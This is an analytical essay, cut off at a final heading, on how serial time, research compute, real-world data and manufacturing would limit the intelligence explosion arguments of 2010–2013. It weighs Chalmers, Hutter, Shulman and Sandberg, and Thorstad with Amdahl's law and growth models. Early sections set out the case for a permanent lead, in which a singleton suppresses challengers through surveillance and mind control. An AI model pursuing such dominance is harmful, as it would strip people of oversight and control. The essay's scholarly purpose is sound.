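# Research bottlenecks in early intelligence explosion arguments, 2010 to 2013

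## The argument for a permanent lead and four limits on research

An intelligence explosion is a rapid process in which AI systems design better AI systems, which design better ones still. The feedback loop behind it is called recursive self-improvement, whether or not the loop accelerates. Between 2010 and 2013, several philosophers and AI theorists worked out why an intelligence explosion might happen and how fast it could go. Some of them concluded that the first project to start one could gain a lead that no rival would ever close. But besides thought, research requires time for steps that must follow one another, computing power to test ideas, measurements of the world, and factories. Whether the lead would last depends partly on how much these four requirements would slow an intelligence explosion.

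The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, had already described the idea in 1959, according to the timeline in Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012). Good named it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine "could design even better machines", and human intelligence would fall far behind. In *The Singularity* (2010), Chalmers credited Good with the basic argument. Good's famous three-sentence passage does not mention a race between rival projects.

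### Five steps to a permanent lead

With the race added, the argument has five steps, and each needs the one before it:

1. An AI system matches human AI researchers.
2. That system improves the design of AI.
3. The improved system makes the next improvement faster, and the loop accelerates.
4. The first project to get this far pulls away from its rivals.
5. The lead becomes permanent.

Step 1, a forecast in 2010, is partly fact by late 2026, though people still set the research priorities. In September OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had its "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's November figures, reported by Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run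 checks*, show uneven abilities. Agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but failed at about three quarters of the complex coding jobs for inference, the running of a finished model.

Steps 2 and 3 are easy to confuse, and Chalmers in 2010 and Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon in 2012 made the general case for both. But an AI could improve AI design without causing an intelligence explosion if each improvement were harder to find than the last. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, describes both outcomes. In one, AI multiplies research productivity tenfold, then a hundredfold, then a thousandfold. In the other, called a fizzle, AI automates more and more of the work, but the results are too small to drive further gains, and capabilities level off early. The participants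 did not agree on which was more likely, and Toner, Beers and colleagues doubted that evidence could settle the question in advance.

Most of the evidence below bears on step 3. In 2010, Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg asked how much spare hardware would be available when the breakthrough came, which affects how abruptly the loop could start. A dispute in 2011 was about whether slow experiments would slow the loop. Laboratory figures from 2025 and 2026 show how much computing power experiments use, and two mathematical models from 2026 address how long each round of improvement takes. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2013 report defended step 3 against several of the limits at once. Protein structure prediction tests one part of his defence, the claim that intelligence can find a way around slow physical work.

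Steps 4 and 5 concern power as well as research, and models of a lead are direct tests of them. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) suggested that an agency with a decisive lead in AI could use its technology to stop others from catching up, and that the resulting singleton might be perpetually stable. A democratic world republic would also count as a singleton, so a singleton need not begin with a decisive lead.

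Step 4 depends on AI speeding up research. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) points out that a few months' head start then means more progress than before, so a rival a few months behind faces a wider gap in capability. Followers can narrow the gap by learning from the leader which ideas work and skipping some of the experiments. Someone could accept steps 1 to 4 and still reject step 5, because faster research does not automatically give the leader control over anyone. For that step, Bostrom's case for stability rests on surveillance, mind control and other security technologies that would let a singleton suppress challengers from within.

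### Four limits

In OpenAI's description of its own research, researchers think of an improvement, write evaluations to judge it, build the infrastructure to test it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and merge the ideas that work into a core training run. A failure at any point can constrain the whole research loop. Every stage requires thinking, but several also involve waiting for a machine to finish or become free.

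Serial time is the time taken by steps that must follow one another, which extra workers cannot shorten. A laboratory that wants to learn from its newest model before designing the next has to let the training run finish. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found that training times for leading language models have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and estimated that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, noted that part of every run consists of computations that must wait for earlier ones. Extra chips allow more runs side by side, but shortening each run takes a technical advance such as faster chips. Trammell also gave the example of a robot factory, which could not double its productivity in ten minutes however many of today's engineers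 joined the team, because people would have to identify, install and test each change, probably over several rounds.

Research compute is computing power used to test ideas, as distinct from training the final model or serving users. A new training algorithm that works well on a small model may not work on a large one, and only a large test, which occupies many chips, will show whether it does. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about a tenth went to the final runs behind released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. If the stock of chips stays the same, a thousand new AI researchers have to share it with the existing ones. Money can relieve this limit, unlike the limit set by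 serial time.

Real-world data means facts that only measurement can supply. Ord wrote that even an optimal reasoner would have to perform experiments to gain knowledge. An AI model faces this limit when it has to learn a job outside the laboratory that built it. An AI company has plenty of records of AI research, since its own staff produce them every day. It has far fewer records of how nurses lift patients or how technicians repair a pump, and someone would have to collect them. Toner and colleagues called this "last-mile" data, and concluded that a company might automate AI research completely and still lack the data its systems need in other fields. A shortage of such data could therefore leave step 3 intact but weaken step 4, because a project far ahead in software does not dominate its rivals if the software cannot do much in the world.

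Physical manufacturing covers the factories and laboratories that turn designs into objects. An AI may design a better chip in an afternoon, but no model can run on the chip until a factory has made it. Developing better factories takes even longer. Ord estimated that a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the most advanced chips, would take on the order of decades to develop. Improving pretraining, the long first stage of training a model, takes on the order of months, and improving a scaffold, the software wrapped around a finished model, can take seconds. Chip production is also hard to speed up from its present level. With capital spending on AI already approaching $1 trillion a year, Epoch AI judged that a further acceleration would require dramatic economic changes.

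### How much a limit slows the whole

Computer scientists have a formula for a process that speeds up only in part. Let p be the share of the work that AI accelerates and s the factor by which it does so. If the old cycle took one unit of time, the untouched work still takes 1 − p, and the accelerated work now takes p/s. The cycle as a whole therefore speeds up by

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

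This is Amdahl's law, which engineers first used to work out how much extra processors would speed up a computer program. If a research cycle takes ten weeks, with seven spent thinking and writing code and three spent waiting for runs, then p is 0.7. Thinking ten times faster cuts the seven weeks to 0.7 and the cycle to 3.7 weeks, a speed-up of 2.7. Infinitely fast thinking still leaves the three weeks of waiting, so the cycle can't become more than 3.3 times faster. The table gives the speed-up for other shares.

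| Share of the cycle spent waiting | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Infinitely fast thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 30% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 70% | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The bottom row resembles heavy engineering. *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (2025), a blog post, guessed that AI could address perhaps 30% of what holds back commercial aviation, which would limit the gain to a factor of about 1.4 even with perfect AI. Prototypes, thousands of hours of physical tests and new production lines make up much of the rest. Similarly, in the ten-week example, once thinking is ten times faster, waiting fills four fifths of the shortened cycle, so speeding up thinking further achieves very little. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the important bottlenecks in its own work, and says compute may matter more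 as other bottlenecks shrink.

A speed-up at the ceiling of 3.3 would still fit a decade of progress into about three years. Ord made the same point about a constant tenfold speed-up, which would bring many of the dangers of an intelligence explosion without changing the basic shape of the growth curve. A fixed ceiling does rule out the acceleration in step 3, at least as far as that depends on going round the loop ever faster. However, each round could still bring a larger improvement than the last, which the formula doesn't account for.

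It also treats the waiting as fixed, and most of the disagreement is about this assumption. Better thinking might shorten the waiting or remove it. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) raises the possibility that more cognitive labour, meaning the thinking that people or AI put into research, could make up for running fewer experiments through more careful design and selection. In the ten-week example, a researcher who chose experiments well enough to halve the waiting would raise the ceiling from 3.3 to 6.7. Cutting the waiting to a tenth would raise it to 33. The reply in *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction*, from an online debate about a forecast of AI-driven research, grants that excellent choices of experiment can make up for some slowness elsewhere, but maintains that the slowest step can still hold back a complex process.

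The nine-month limit on training runs depends in part on the speed of research. The limit comes from a trade-off, since a developer who starts later has better algorithms and chips but less time to train before a given date. In a simple model of this trade-off, the best length for a run is one divided by the combined rate of improvement. Epoch AI estimates a threefold gain a year from algorithms and a 1.35-fold gain from hardware, which gives 1/(ln 3 + ln 1.35) years, or 8.6 months. If AI researchers made algorithms improve ten times as fast, the same calculation would give about one month.

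Simulation and automated laboratories could substitute for some measurements and physical tests. Roboticists already rely on simulation for many tasks, and materials scientists have begun to use "self-driving" laboratories that run experiments without people. Toner and colleagues thought it unclear how far either approach would extend to other fields. A simulator's accuracy depends on the measurements used to build it, so in fields where measurements are scarce, the need to collect them may still limit research.

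### Omitting a limit, setting it aside, arguing around it

Texts from 2010 to 2013 treated these limits quite differently, and calling all four "neglected" would be unfair to some of them. A text can omit a limit, as Good's 1965 paragraph does when it counts the design of machines as an intellectual activity but leaves out who builds the machine, with what, and how long that takes. A text can also name a limit and set it aside, for instance by granting that chip factories might slow things down and then assuming, for the sake of argument, that there are enough chips. Or it can argue that a clever enough system would find a way around the limit. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) does this with chip factories, imagining an AI that first rewrites its own software or gains access to existing computers.

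An author can leave a limit out, set it aside or argue around it, and each calls for a different kind of criticism. If an author leaves a limit out, the conclusion may still be right, but the argument is incomplete until somebody supplies the missing estimate. If an author sets a limit aside, critics need to examine the reason, if there is one, because an assumption made to keep a discussion short cannot support a forecast. An author who argues around a limit is claiming that intelligence can replace waiting, chips, measurements or factories to some particular degree, and evidence can count for or against that claim. The same author may well omit manufacturing, set research compute aside and argue at length about serial time, so a report has to describe how the author treats each limit separately.

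## Chalmers in 2010 and Muehlhauser and Salamon in 2012: the general argument

In a 2010 paper, the philosopher David Chalmers gave the most careful early statement of step 3, the accelerating loop. He distinguished three levels of machine intelligence. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ is as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI before long, AI+ soon after AI, and AI++ soon after AI+. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, though he thought "within years" would also be reasonable for the later steps. Every premise carries the proviso "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems.

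For the first premise, Chalmers argued that the brain is a machine, which people will eventually be able to emulate. He added that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers should be able to produce it much faster. The second premise relies on what he called extendible methods, which people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction is not obviously extendible, and neither is emulating a brain ever more accurately. Machine learning probably is, because researchers can improve the learning algorithm and extend the learning process. The third premise is Good's argument that better machines would design even better ones.

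### The proportionality thesis

Good took for granted that a more intelligent machine would be better at designing machines. Chalmers made this assumption explicit as the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Since people disagree about what intelligence is, he also gave a version that works for any capacity, such as programming ability.

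Let G(x) measure how much of the capacity a system x has, and let G′(x) be the highest G among the systems that x can create. Call the human designers AI₀, and suppose they can create AI₁, which beats them by a factor δ greater than 1. If G′ rises at least in proportion to G, then AI₁ can create a system at least δ times as good as the best that AI₀ could create, and therefore at least δ times as good as itself. After n rounds,

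G(AIₙ) ≥ δⁿ × G(AI₀)

With a gain of 10% a round, δ is 1.1, and 49 rounds give a hundredfold improvement.

The exponent is the number of rounds, and the proportionality thesis can hold however long each round takes. 49 rounds would take about a year if designing, building and testing a successor took a week, and about half a century if it took a year. To conclude that AI++ will come "soon after" AI+, Chalmers needed a further premise, that AI+ will run on hardware much faster than the human brain. Faster hardware shortens the time spent thinking in each round, but he did not discuss the rest of the round. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the length of a full round the generation time and treats it as pivotal.

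The omission matters more in a companion idea, the speed explosion, which Chalmers traced to a 1985 article by Ray Solomonoff. Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years, and that human-level AIs then take over the design of processors. The first doubling takes them two years, the next takes one because they now think twice as fast, the next six months, and so on. The sum is four years, by which time there have been infinitely many doublings. (He noted that the laws of physics would intervene.)

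But if three of the first 24 months go to manufacturing the new chip, and manufacturing never gets faster, the rounds last 24 months, 13.5 months, 8.25 months and so on, approaching three months. Computing speed would still eventually double about every three months, or grow sixteenfold a year, for as long as the designers kept finding improvements. That growth is exponential and never reaches infinity. Chalmers kept the speed explosion separate from his main argument, and he distrusted forecasts based on hardware trends because he thought software was the biggest bottleneck on the way to AI.

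### Obstacles and defeaters

Chalmers divided the ways an intelligence explosion might fail to happen into three groups. One group, structural obstacles, would break the loop itself. Intelligence might have an upper limit close to the human level, humans might be unable to create anything more intelligent than themselves, or returns might diminish. He took diminishing returns most seriously. In his example, a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on, so all the rounds together add only about 21%. He replied that small differences between designers can make large differences to what they design. His example was Turing, who helped produce the computer when an average person would have produced nothing important.

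Correlation obstacles would not stop the loop but would make it uninteresting, for instance if programming ability exploded without improving scientific or social abilities. Manifestation obstacles are defeaters, which can be motivational, such as a decision not to build AI+, or situational, such as wars and resource shortages. Chalmers considered motivational defeaters the most likely.

This catalogue includes only one of the four limits on research, and only in a general form. Chalmers noted that most feedback loops in nature lose momentum for lack of resources such as energy. He answered that foreseeable energy supplies would probably last for many generations of AI+, that AI+ would probably find new ways to exploit energy, and that something similar applies to money and "other social resources". This brief answer concerns how much energy exists, and a sufficient supply in the long run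 would not help a laboratory that is short of chips this year.

In a separate part of the paper, on keeping an AI safely inside a simulated world, Chalmers observed that the speed and capacity of the host computer would limit any self-amplification. He thought this might be good, since people could study early systems without worrying about an explosion. The same reasoning applies to an AI that has to split a fixed stock of chips between running itself and running its research experiments, but he did not apply it in the main argument. He also left out manufacturing, even though the speed explosion depends on making one new processor after another. Nor did he discuss the need to measure the world, which would remain even for a system that had every scientific ability but lacked the facts. The correlation obstacles come closest to this problem, but they are about whether one ability brings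 another with it.

Chalmers wrote in a footnote that a shortage of resources could count either as a defeater, meaning an unfavourable circumstance that prevents a system from using its capacity, or as a sign that the system never had the capacity. He thought the choice would not matter much for his purposes, but it matters a good deal for a forecast. If a shortage of chips is a defeater, the conclusion still holds but does not apply to a world that is short of chips. If it is a lack of capacity, the proportionality thesis may be false.

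Chalmers also did not argue for a permanent lead. He considered the suggestion that a single AI+ that valued creating greater AI+ would make an explosion inevitable. He wrote that this might be right if that system came first, but that otherwise other AI+ systems might control it and block its path to greater AI+.

The paper drew 26 commentaries. In his 2012 reply, Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of them focused on the proportionality thesis, because he thought the success of his arguments might depend largely on it. He also repeated a parody that tests the thesis well. A teacher at a talk in Berkeley had pointed out that if people could train a superteacher, better than any existing teacher, the superteacher could train even better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Most people will think this argument fails, perhaps because a teacher who is 10% better does not produce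 pupils who are 10% better at teaching, or because pupils' brains have limits. Anyone who accepts the same argument for machines has to explain why designing AI is different.

The reply also relies on speed. Chalmers wrote that even if there were little room for better algorithms, a being that could achieve in one second what hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years on the Manhattan Project would be many levels beyond us. The example is awkward because most of the project's money went to the plants that separated uranium and made plutonium, and a mind that could do all the physics in a second would still have had to wait for those plants.

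### The advantages of digital minds

Chalmers argued from what a better designer could design. A second line of argument began with the ways in which software differs from a brain. Salamon and Bostrom, in *The Intelligence Explosion*, an extended abstract from January 2011, listed four reasons to expect a rapid transition once human-level AI exists:

- Software can run at high serial speeds, and faster still when faster hardware arrives.
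- People can copy it, so the population of digital minds can grow until it fills the available hardware.
- People can edit and test AIs with the speed and precision of editing software.
- An AI that improves itself improves the thing that does the improving.

The abstract states that its argument does not depend on Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Salamon and Bostrom argued that if software were the last obstacle to AI, enough hardware might already exist to run AIs far faster than human thought, a situation now called a hardware overhang. They also used history to warn against assuming that innovation always takes years. In early prehistory, human infrastructure took about a million years to grow enough to support another million people at subsistence level. By 5000 BC that growth took two centuries, and today the world economy grows by that much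 every ninety minutes.

The abstract treats computing power as a limit on the number of minds. Owners would keep buying hardware for new copies until a copy earned less than its computation cost. Salamon and Bostrom did not consider how much computation those copies would need for their experiments. The third item on the list comes closest to a claim about experiments, and it has become the least accurate. Changing a line of code is still quick, but testing the change can require a long and expensive training run.

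Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon expanded the case in a 2012 chapter, *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*. They listed seven advantages for digital minds: more computational resources, faster communication than nerve fibres allow, longer chains of sequential operations, easy duplication, easy editing, better coordination of goals between copies, and improved rationality. They did not assume that Moore's law would continue, that hardware trends determine progress in software, or that faster computers necessarily mean faster thought.

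These disclaimers protect the chapter from critics who attacked the whole idea as an extrapolation of chip speeds. They also remove the premise Chalmers used to conclude "soon after". Without faster thought, the argument for a short round depends on the other advantages, mainly copying and editing, and copying does not reduce serial time.

Muehlhauser and Salamon mentioned experiments, but always as something that computing makes easier. They listed cheap computing among the developments that might speed up the arrival of human-level AI, because it would permit much more experimentation with algorithms. They also listed very large datasets, which they credited for recent progress in speech recognition and translation. In discussing editing, they imagined researchers adjusting dozens of settings in an emulated brain to see which ones improved it. They did not ask whether the need for experiments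 or data would slow an AI once it was improving itself. They noted a significant debate over how fast the takeoff would be and whether it would end in a singleton or in several superintelligences, but declined to enter it. The chapter therefore names steps 4 and 5 but sets them aside, and it would be wrong to cite it as an argument for a permanent lead.

### Fast minds in a slow world

The AI theorist Hutter agreed with nearly everything in Chalmers's paper. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), he distinguished an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, which is a rapid increase in computational resources, and argued that a speed explosion need not lead to an intelligence explosion.

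Hutter's analysis starts with an agent that interacts with an environment. If both speed up equally, their interaction stays the same, and the agent cannot detect the speedup without an outside clock. If only the environment speeds up, the agent gets more information for each action, just as a worker with slow colleagues would get more done if they answered faster. If only the agent speeds up, it has more time to think about each observation but becomes "deprived of information". Hutter expected better decisions in this last case, though he suspected a limit to what anyone can do with limited information.

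This is the closest any of these early papers comes to describing the limits set by serial time and real-world data. An AI researcher that thinks a hundred times faster than a person would experience a three-month training run as 25 years of waiting. It could use the time to plan, but after the first subjective year or so it would probably have worked out most of what it could learn from the previous run. Faster chips help because they shorten both the thinking and the training run, which is Hutter's first case. A more efficient way to run the finished AI would speed up only the thinking, so training would take just as long and the wait would seem longer to the AI.

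Chalmers replied that insiders would probably notice a speed explosion, because they could compare themselves with the "unaccelerated processes" that remained in the world. He was describing what insiders would perceive, but if they are doing research, some of those processes will be the experiments and factories they depend on.

Hutter also briefly addressed the other limits. He wrote that new computers have to come from factories, and assumed that the insiders would send out blueprints for better computers and better machines to build them "at an accelerated pace". He did not estimate how quickly a factory can follow a blueprint. He remarked that new physics would be hard to discover inside a virtual world. He also thought an intelligence explosion on a fixed amount of computing power was implausible, even with better algorithms. Epoch AI's later estimate that algorithms improve about threefold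 a year makes this view look too pessimistic, although laboratories achieved those gains while their stocks of chips were growing.

### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) returned to the question that Chalmers wished his commentators had taken up. Thorstad was willing to grant that AI would reach roughly human level, but he doubted that its intelligence would then keep growing until machines were orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

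He made two objections to the Turing example. First, it comes from a single moment very early in the history of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it is weak evidence about much later rounds of self-improvement. Second, it conflates intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer. Both objections seem right, and they leave the proportionality thesis with very little direct support, though they don't show that it is false.

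Thorstad used the same arithmetic as Amdahl's law to argue that if a tenth of a process cannot speed up, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. He suggested that algorithms could be one such bottleneck, because some may already be close to the best possible. Hardware could be another, because improving it requires people to mine materials, build plants and equipment, and generate and distribute large amounts of energy. He found it implausible that all of this could become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

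Thorstad first concluded that any remaining bottleneck would slow recursive self-improvement. A few pages later, he wrote in his summary that a single bottleneck is "enough to halt an intelligence explosion". The arithmetic supports the first claim, but it supports the second only if an intelligence explosion has to keep accelerating through several orders of magnitude, which is how Thorstad defined it. A constant tenfold speed-up would not meet that definition, despite its dangers.

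Thorstad's evidence for diminishing returns comes from other fields. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Semiconductor research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept Moore's law going only by spending vastly more on research. Thorstad argued that returns diminish because of the nature of the problems, not the researchers, so AIs doing research would face diminishing returns too.

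A weaker objection is that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. Thorstad cited work showing that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in, for example, chess ratings. But each equal step in a chess rating multiplies the odds of winning by the same factor, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Chalmers had conceded in 2010 that if his argument works for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for some rescaled version of that measure. The length of a research round, or the number of rounds in a year, is easier to argue about because everyone measures it in the same units.

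### Replies to Thorstad

The best reply to the objections is to defend a weaker version of the singularity hypothesis. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025), in *Rebooting the Singularity*, distinguished a weak version from a strong one and argued that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety, has better arguments for it and is much less vulnerable to the objections. They also defended the strong version, using evidence from machine learning and a mathematical model. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes a similar position. It concedes that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable but maintains that self-improvement could quickly change capabilities in ways that matter for safety.

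This is a good answer to the argument from bottlenecks, because a temporary tenfold speed-up is compatible with every bottleneck on Thorstad's list. It is less useful for arguing that a lead would be permanent. Thorstad pointed out that if superintelligence emerges more slowly, rivals have more time to compete for power and everyone else has more time to react, so the case for a singleton needs further argument.

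Part of the disagreement is about how much copies of an AI add. In an online discussion of Kirk-Giannini and Davidson's paper, a critic objected that the copies are identical, while each human researcher brings different ideas, training and background. Kirk-Giannini answered that the copies could retrain and develop new ideas, while a company that hires more and more humans has to accept weaker candidates. The critic agreed that a few copies would help but expected diminishing returns from more, because a company staffed entirely by copies of one engineer would have all her blind spots.

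*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) turns the contest between better researchers and harder problems into an inequality, which the proportionality thesis never was. In its model the growth rate g of AI technology depends on the level of technology A and on research capacity R:

g = c × R^λ / A^β

Here c is a constant, λ allows for duplicated effort, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If better technology raises research capacity in proportion to A^ε, then g is proportional to A^(λε − β), and growth accelerates only if λε is greater than β. With λ at 0.8 and β at 1, for example, ε has to exceed 1.25.

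The model represents bottlenecks through ε, which in the long run settles at the smaller of two numbers. The first describes how fast effective compute (computing power adjusted for software efficiency) grows. The second describes how fast the tasks that only humans can do stop holding research back. If the first is 2 and the second is 1, then ε is 1 and growth slows down in the example above, and raising the first to 20 would change nothing. Thorstad's claim that one bottleneck is enough therefore holds in this model if the bottleneck keeps ε below the threshold. Otherwise growth still accelerates, but less than it would have without the bottleneck.

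## Shulman and Sandberg in 2010: spare hardware after a breakthrough

In October 2010, Carl Shulman, of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and Anders Sandberg, a researcher in Oxford, presented a paper at a conference in Munich on how an intelligence explosion would go if Chalmers was right that software was the main obstacle. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg 2010) begins with an argument that Hans Moravec, Ray Solomonoff and Vernor Vinge had each made in some form. Hardware improves exponentially, so within a few decades processing power greater than the human brain's will be cheap. Somebody will then probably write the software for human-level AI within about twenty years, so human-level AI will probably exist before 2060.

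The day after the talk, Sandberg summarised it in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). He found it plausible that hardware would get cheap enough, and moderately plausible that human-level AI would lead to an intelligence explosion, because people can copy a skilled AI and run it fast, and because evolution did not optimise humans for AI research. Critics such as Jaron Lanier, Douglas Hofstadter and Chalmers usually attacked the premise that cheap enough hardware would lead to human-level AI, since people can have a powerful computer without knowing how to program it. Shulman and Sandberg asked what each side of that dispute should expect to happen next.

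### Early and gradual, or late and sudden

If the software is easy once the hardware exists, somebody will build a human-level AI as soon as any computer can run one, and that computer will be among the largest anyone can afford. Sandberg's examples were the future counterparts of Google's servers and of Sequoia, a supercomputer that the American government had on order. The first AI will take up nearly the whole machine, leaving little room for a second. Running more AIs, or faster ones, will require more hardware, so at first the intelligence explosion can go only as fast as hardware improves.

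Now suppose the software is hard to develop. Hardware passes the level of the human brain and keeps improving for years while researchers look for the missing ideas. By the time they find them, there is far more computing power than one AI needs, so the owners can run many copies at once. Sandberg called this surplus a hardware overhang. He treated an AI's effective intelligence as proportional to the fast hardware available to it, whether the owner uses that hardware for speed, a bigger mind or more copies.

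If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, a twenty-year delay in finding the software allows ten doublings, or a factor of 1,024. If a machine could barely have run one AI at the start of the delay, a machine of the same price could run a thousand at the end. With easy software, the AI population also grows a thousandfold, but gradually, over the twenty years. Sandberg concluded that optimists about software should expect an early explosion that starts gradually, while pessimists should expect a late and very sharp one. He thought it hard to argue coherently for an explosion that is both late and smooth.

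People have since used "overhang" in several senses. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* uses it much as Sandberg did, for a situation in which the hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when somebody develops the software. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* applies it to cases where new algorithms use existing computers far more efficiently than the old ones did. *Taboo “compute overhang”* suggests reserving the term for cases where developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs, and advises most people to avoid it or define it. Whether an overhang exists today can therefore depend on which sense is meant.

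### How much hardware had helped

Much of the talk reviewed evidence on whether better hardware improves AI performance. Sandberg reported that the link existed but was weak in many domains. Faster computers had brought striking improvements in chess, text processing and computer vision. They had also made larger datasets usable, and the growth of the computer industry had drawn more clever people into the field. But better software often produced bigger jumps. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved nearly as much.

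Other figures support this. According to a 2010 report by the American president's science advisers, cited in the LessWrong entry, computers solved a standard production-planning problem 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000. *Measuring hardware overhang* found that a recent version of the chess program Stockfish, running on a 1994 personal computer, would match the rating of Deep Blue, the supercomputer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone with the right program could have had a world-class chess machine at home three years before Deep Blue's win, a small hardware overhang that nobody noticed at the time.

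Both examples come from well-defined problems that programmers had worked on for decades, and the chess result does not carry over to programs based on neural networks, which cope worse with slow hardware. Neural networks also make Sandberg's billionfold comparison look different now. *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015) noted that observers were crediting faster hardware with much of the recent progress in deep learning. Today's training methods can make good use of a million times more computing power, which the programs of 1990 could not have done. The weak link Shulman and Sandberg found between hardware and AI progress was real, but it depended on the algorithms of the time, and a single change of method could undo it.

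### Serial bottlenecks before and after the breakthrough

Sandberg attributed the disappointing record to three "serial bottlenecks". First, the algorithmic inventions that AI needs are very rare. Second, they require insight, or work that does not go faster with more people, so 10,000 researchers working for a year probably can't beat 1,000 working for ten years. Third, researchers have to design and run experiments, which takes time, and they can't move on until they have the results. This describes the limit set by serial time more clearly than Chalmers's paper or Muehlhauser and Salamon's chapter does.

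Sandberg leaves these bottlenecks out of the second half of his summary, where copies of the AI fill the spare hardware and make a "rapid and sharp" explosion possible. But copies of an AI researcher are additional researchers. If 10,000 people cannot do in one year what 1,000 do in ten, it is unclear why 10,000 copies could. The copies would still have to design and run experiments, and wait for the results before moving on. Sandberg used serial time to explain forty years of slow progress, but gave no reason why it would stop mattering in his forecast.

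The best reason he could have given is speed. His comparison of 1,000 and 10,000 researchers is about the number of workers, but spare hardware can also make each worker faster. A thousand AIs that think ten times as fast as people can each do ten years of thinking in one year, with each idea building on the one before. Salamon and Bostrom relied on this a few months later, adding that most AI researchers of the day suspected software to be the bottleneck. When research is waiting for somebody to have an idea, faster thinking removes the limit, which extra staff cannot do.

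Spare hardware would also help with experiments. *Modeling Progress in AI* lists this among the ways hardware speeds up software, since researchers with more hardware can run more experiments, and a wider range of them, in a given time. A researcher who needs the result of one test before choosing between two follow-up tests can avoid the wait by running both follow-ups in advance and discarding one. But the number of paths to prepare for doubles with each two-way choice, so a chain of ten choices has 1,024 paths and a chain of twenty has over a million. A thousandfold overhang would therefore cover about ten steps of such a chain at once, if the AIs used all of it for experiments and none for running copies of themselves.

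A defender of the sharp explosion could also say that the rare inventions have already been made by then. On this view, the decades of slow progress were a search for the design of a human-level AI, which ends once that AI exists. If intelligence is proportional to hardware, the owners can go from one AI to a thousand, or from a human-level AI to a much more capable one, by adding hardware, without inventing anything else.

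This seems right, and it makes a sudden jump easy to believe. But it falls well short of justifying an intelligence explosion, because the jump is only as large as the overhang and happens only once. Any further growth depends on new designs, which the AIs have to develop through research, so experiments matter again. In terms of the five steps to a permanent lead, the overhang gives the first project a large workforce overnight, but it does not show that each improvement makes the next one faster.

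How sharp the rest of the explosion would be depends on how much of the research cycle consists of experiments that extra chips cannot shorten. If these experiments take up only a tenth of the cycle, Amdahl's law still allows research to speed up as much as tenfold, which would not be smooth. If they take up most of the cycle, the explosion could be both late and fairly smooth, contrary to Sandberg's conclusion. The number of AI researchers would jump first, and then the pace of research would increase modestly.

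*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (September 2026) also separates running AIs from improving them. In its model, developers can deploy an AI only if existing chips, power and data centres can supply the computing power it requires. Physical headroom, which describes how much room the infrastructure leaves when the software reaches human level, is set to 8, 2 or 0.75. With a headroom of 8, infrastructure stays ahead of the software, as in Sandberg's late and sharp case. At lower values, physical construction can hold back deployment. But the constraint does not directly change how strongly AI improves AI at a given level of capability, so a chip shortage in this part of the model delays the use of better systems without slowing the research that produces them. Like Sandberg's summary, this part covers only the chips that AIs run on, not those they need for experiments.

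### The largest clusters anyone can afford

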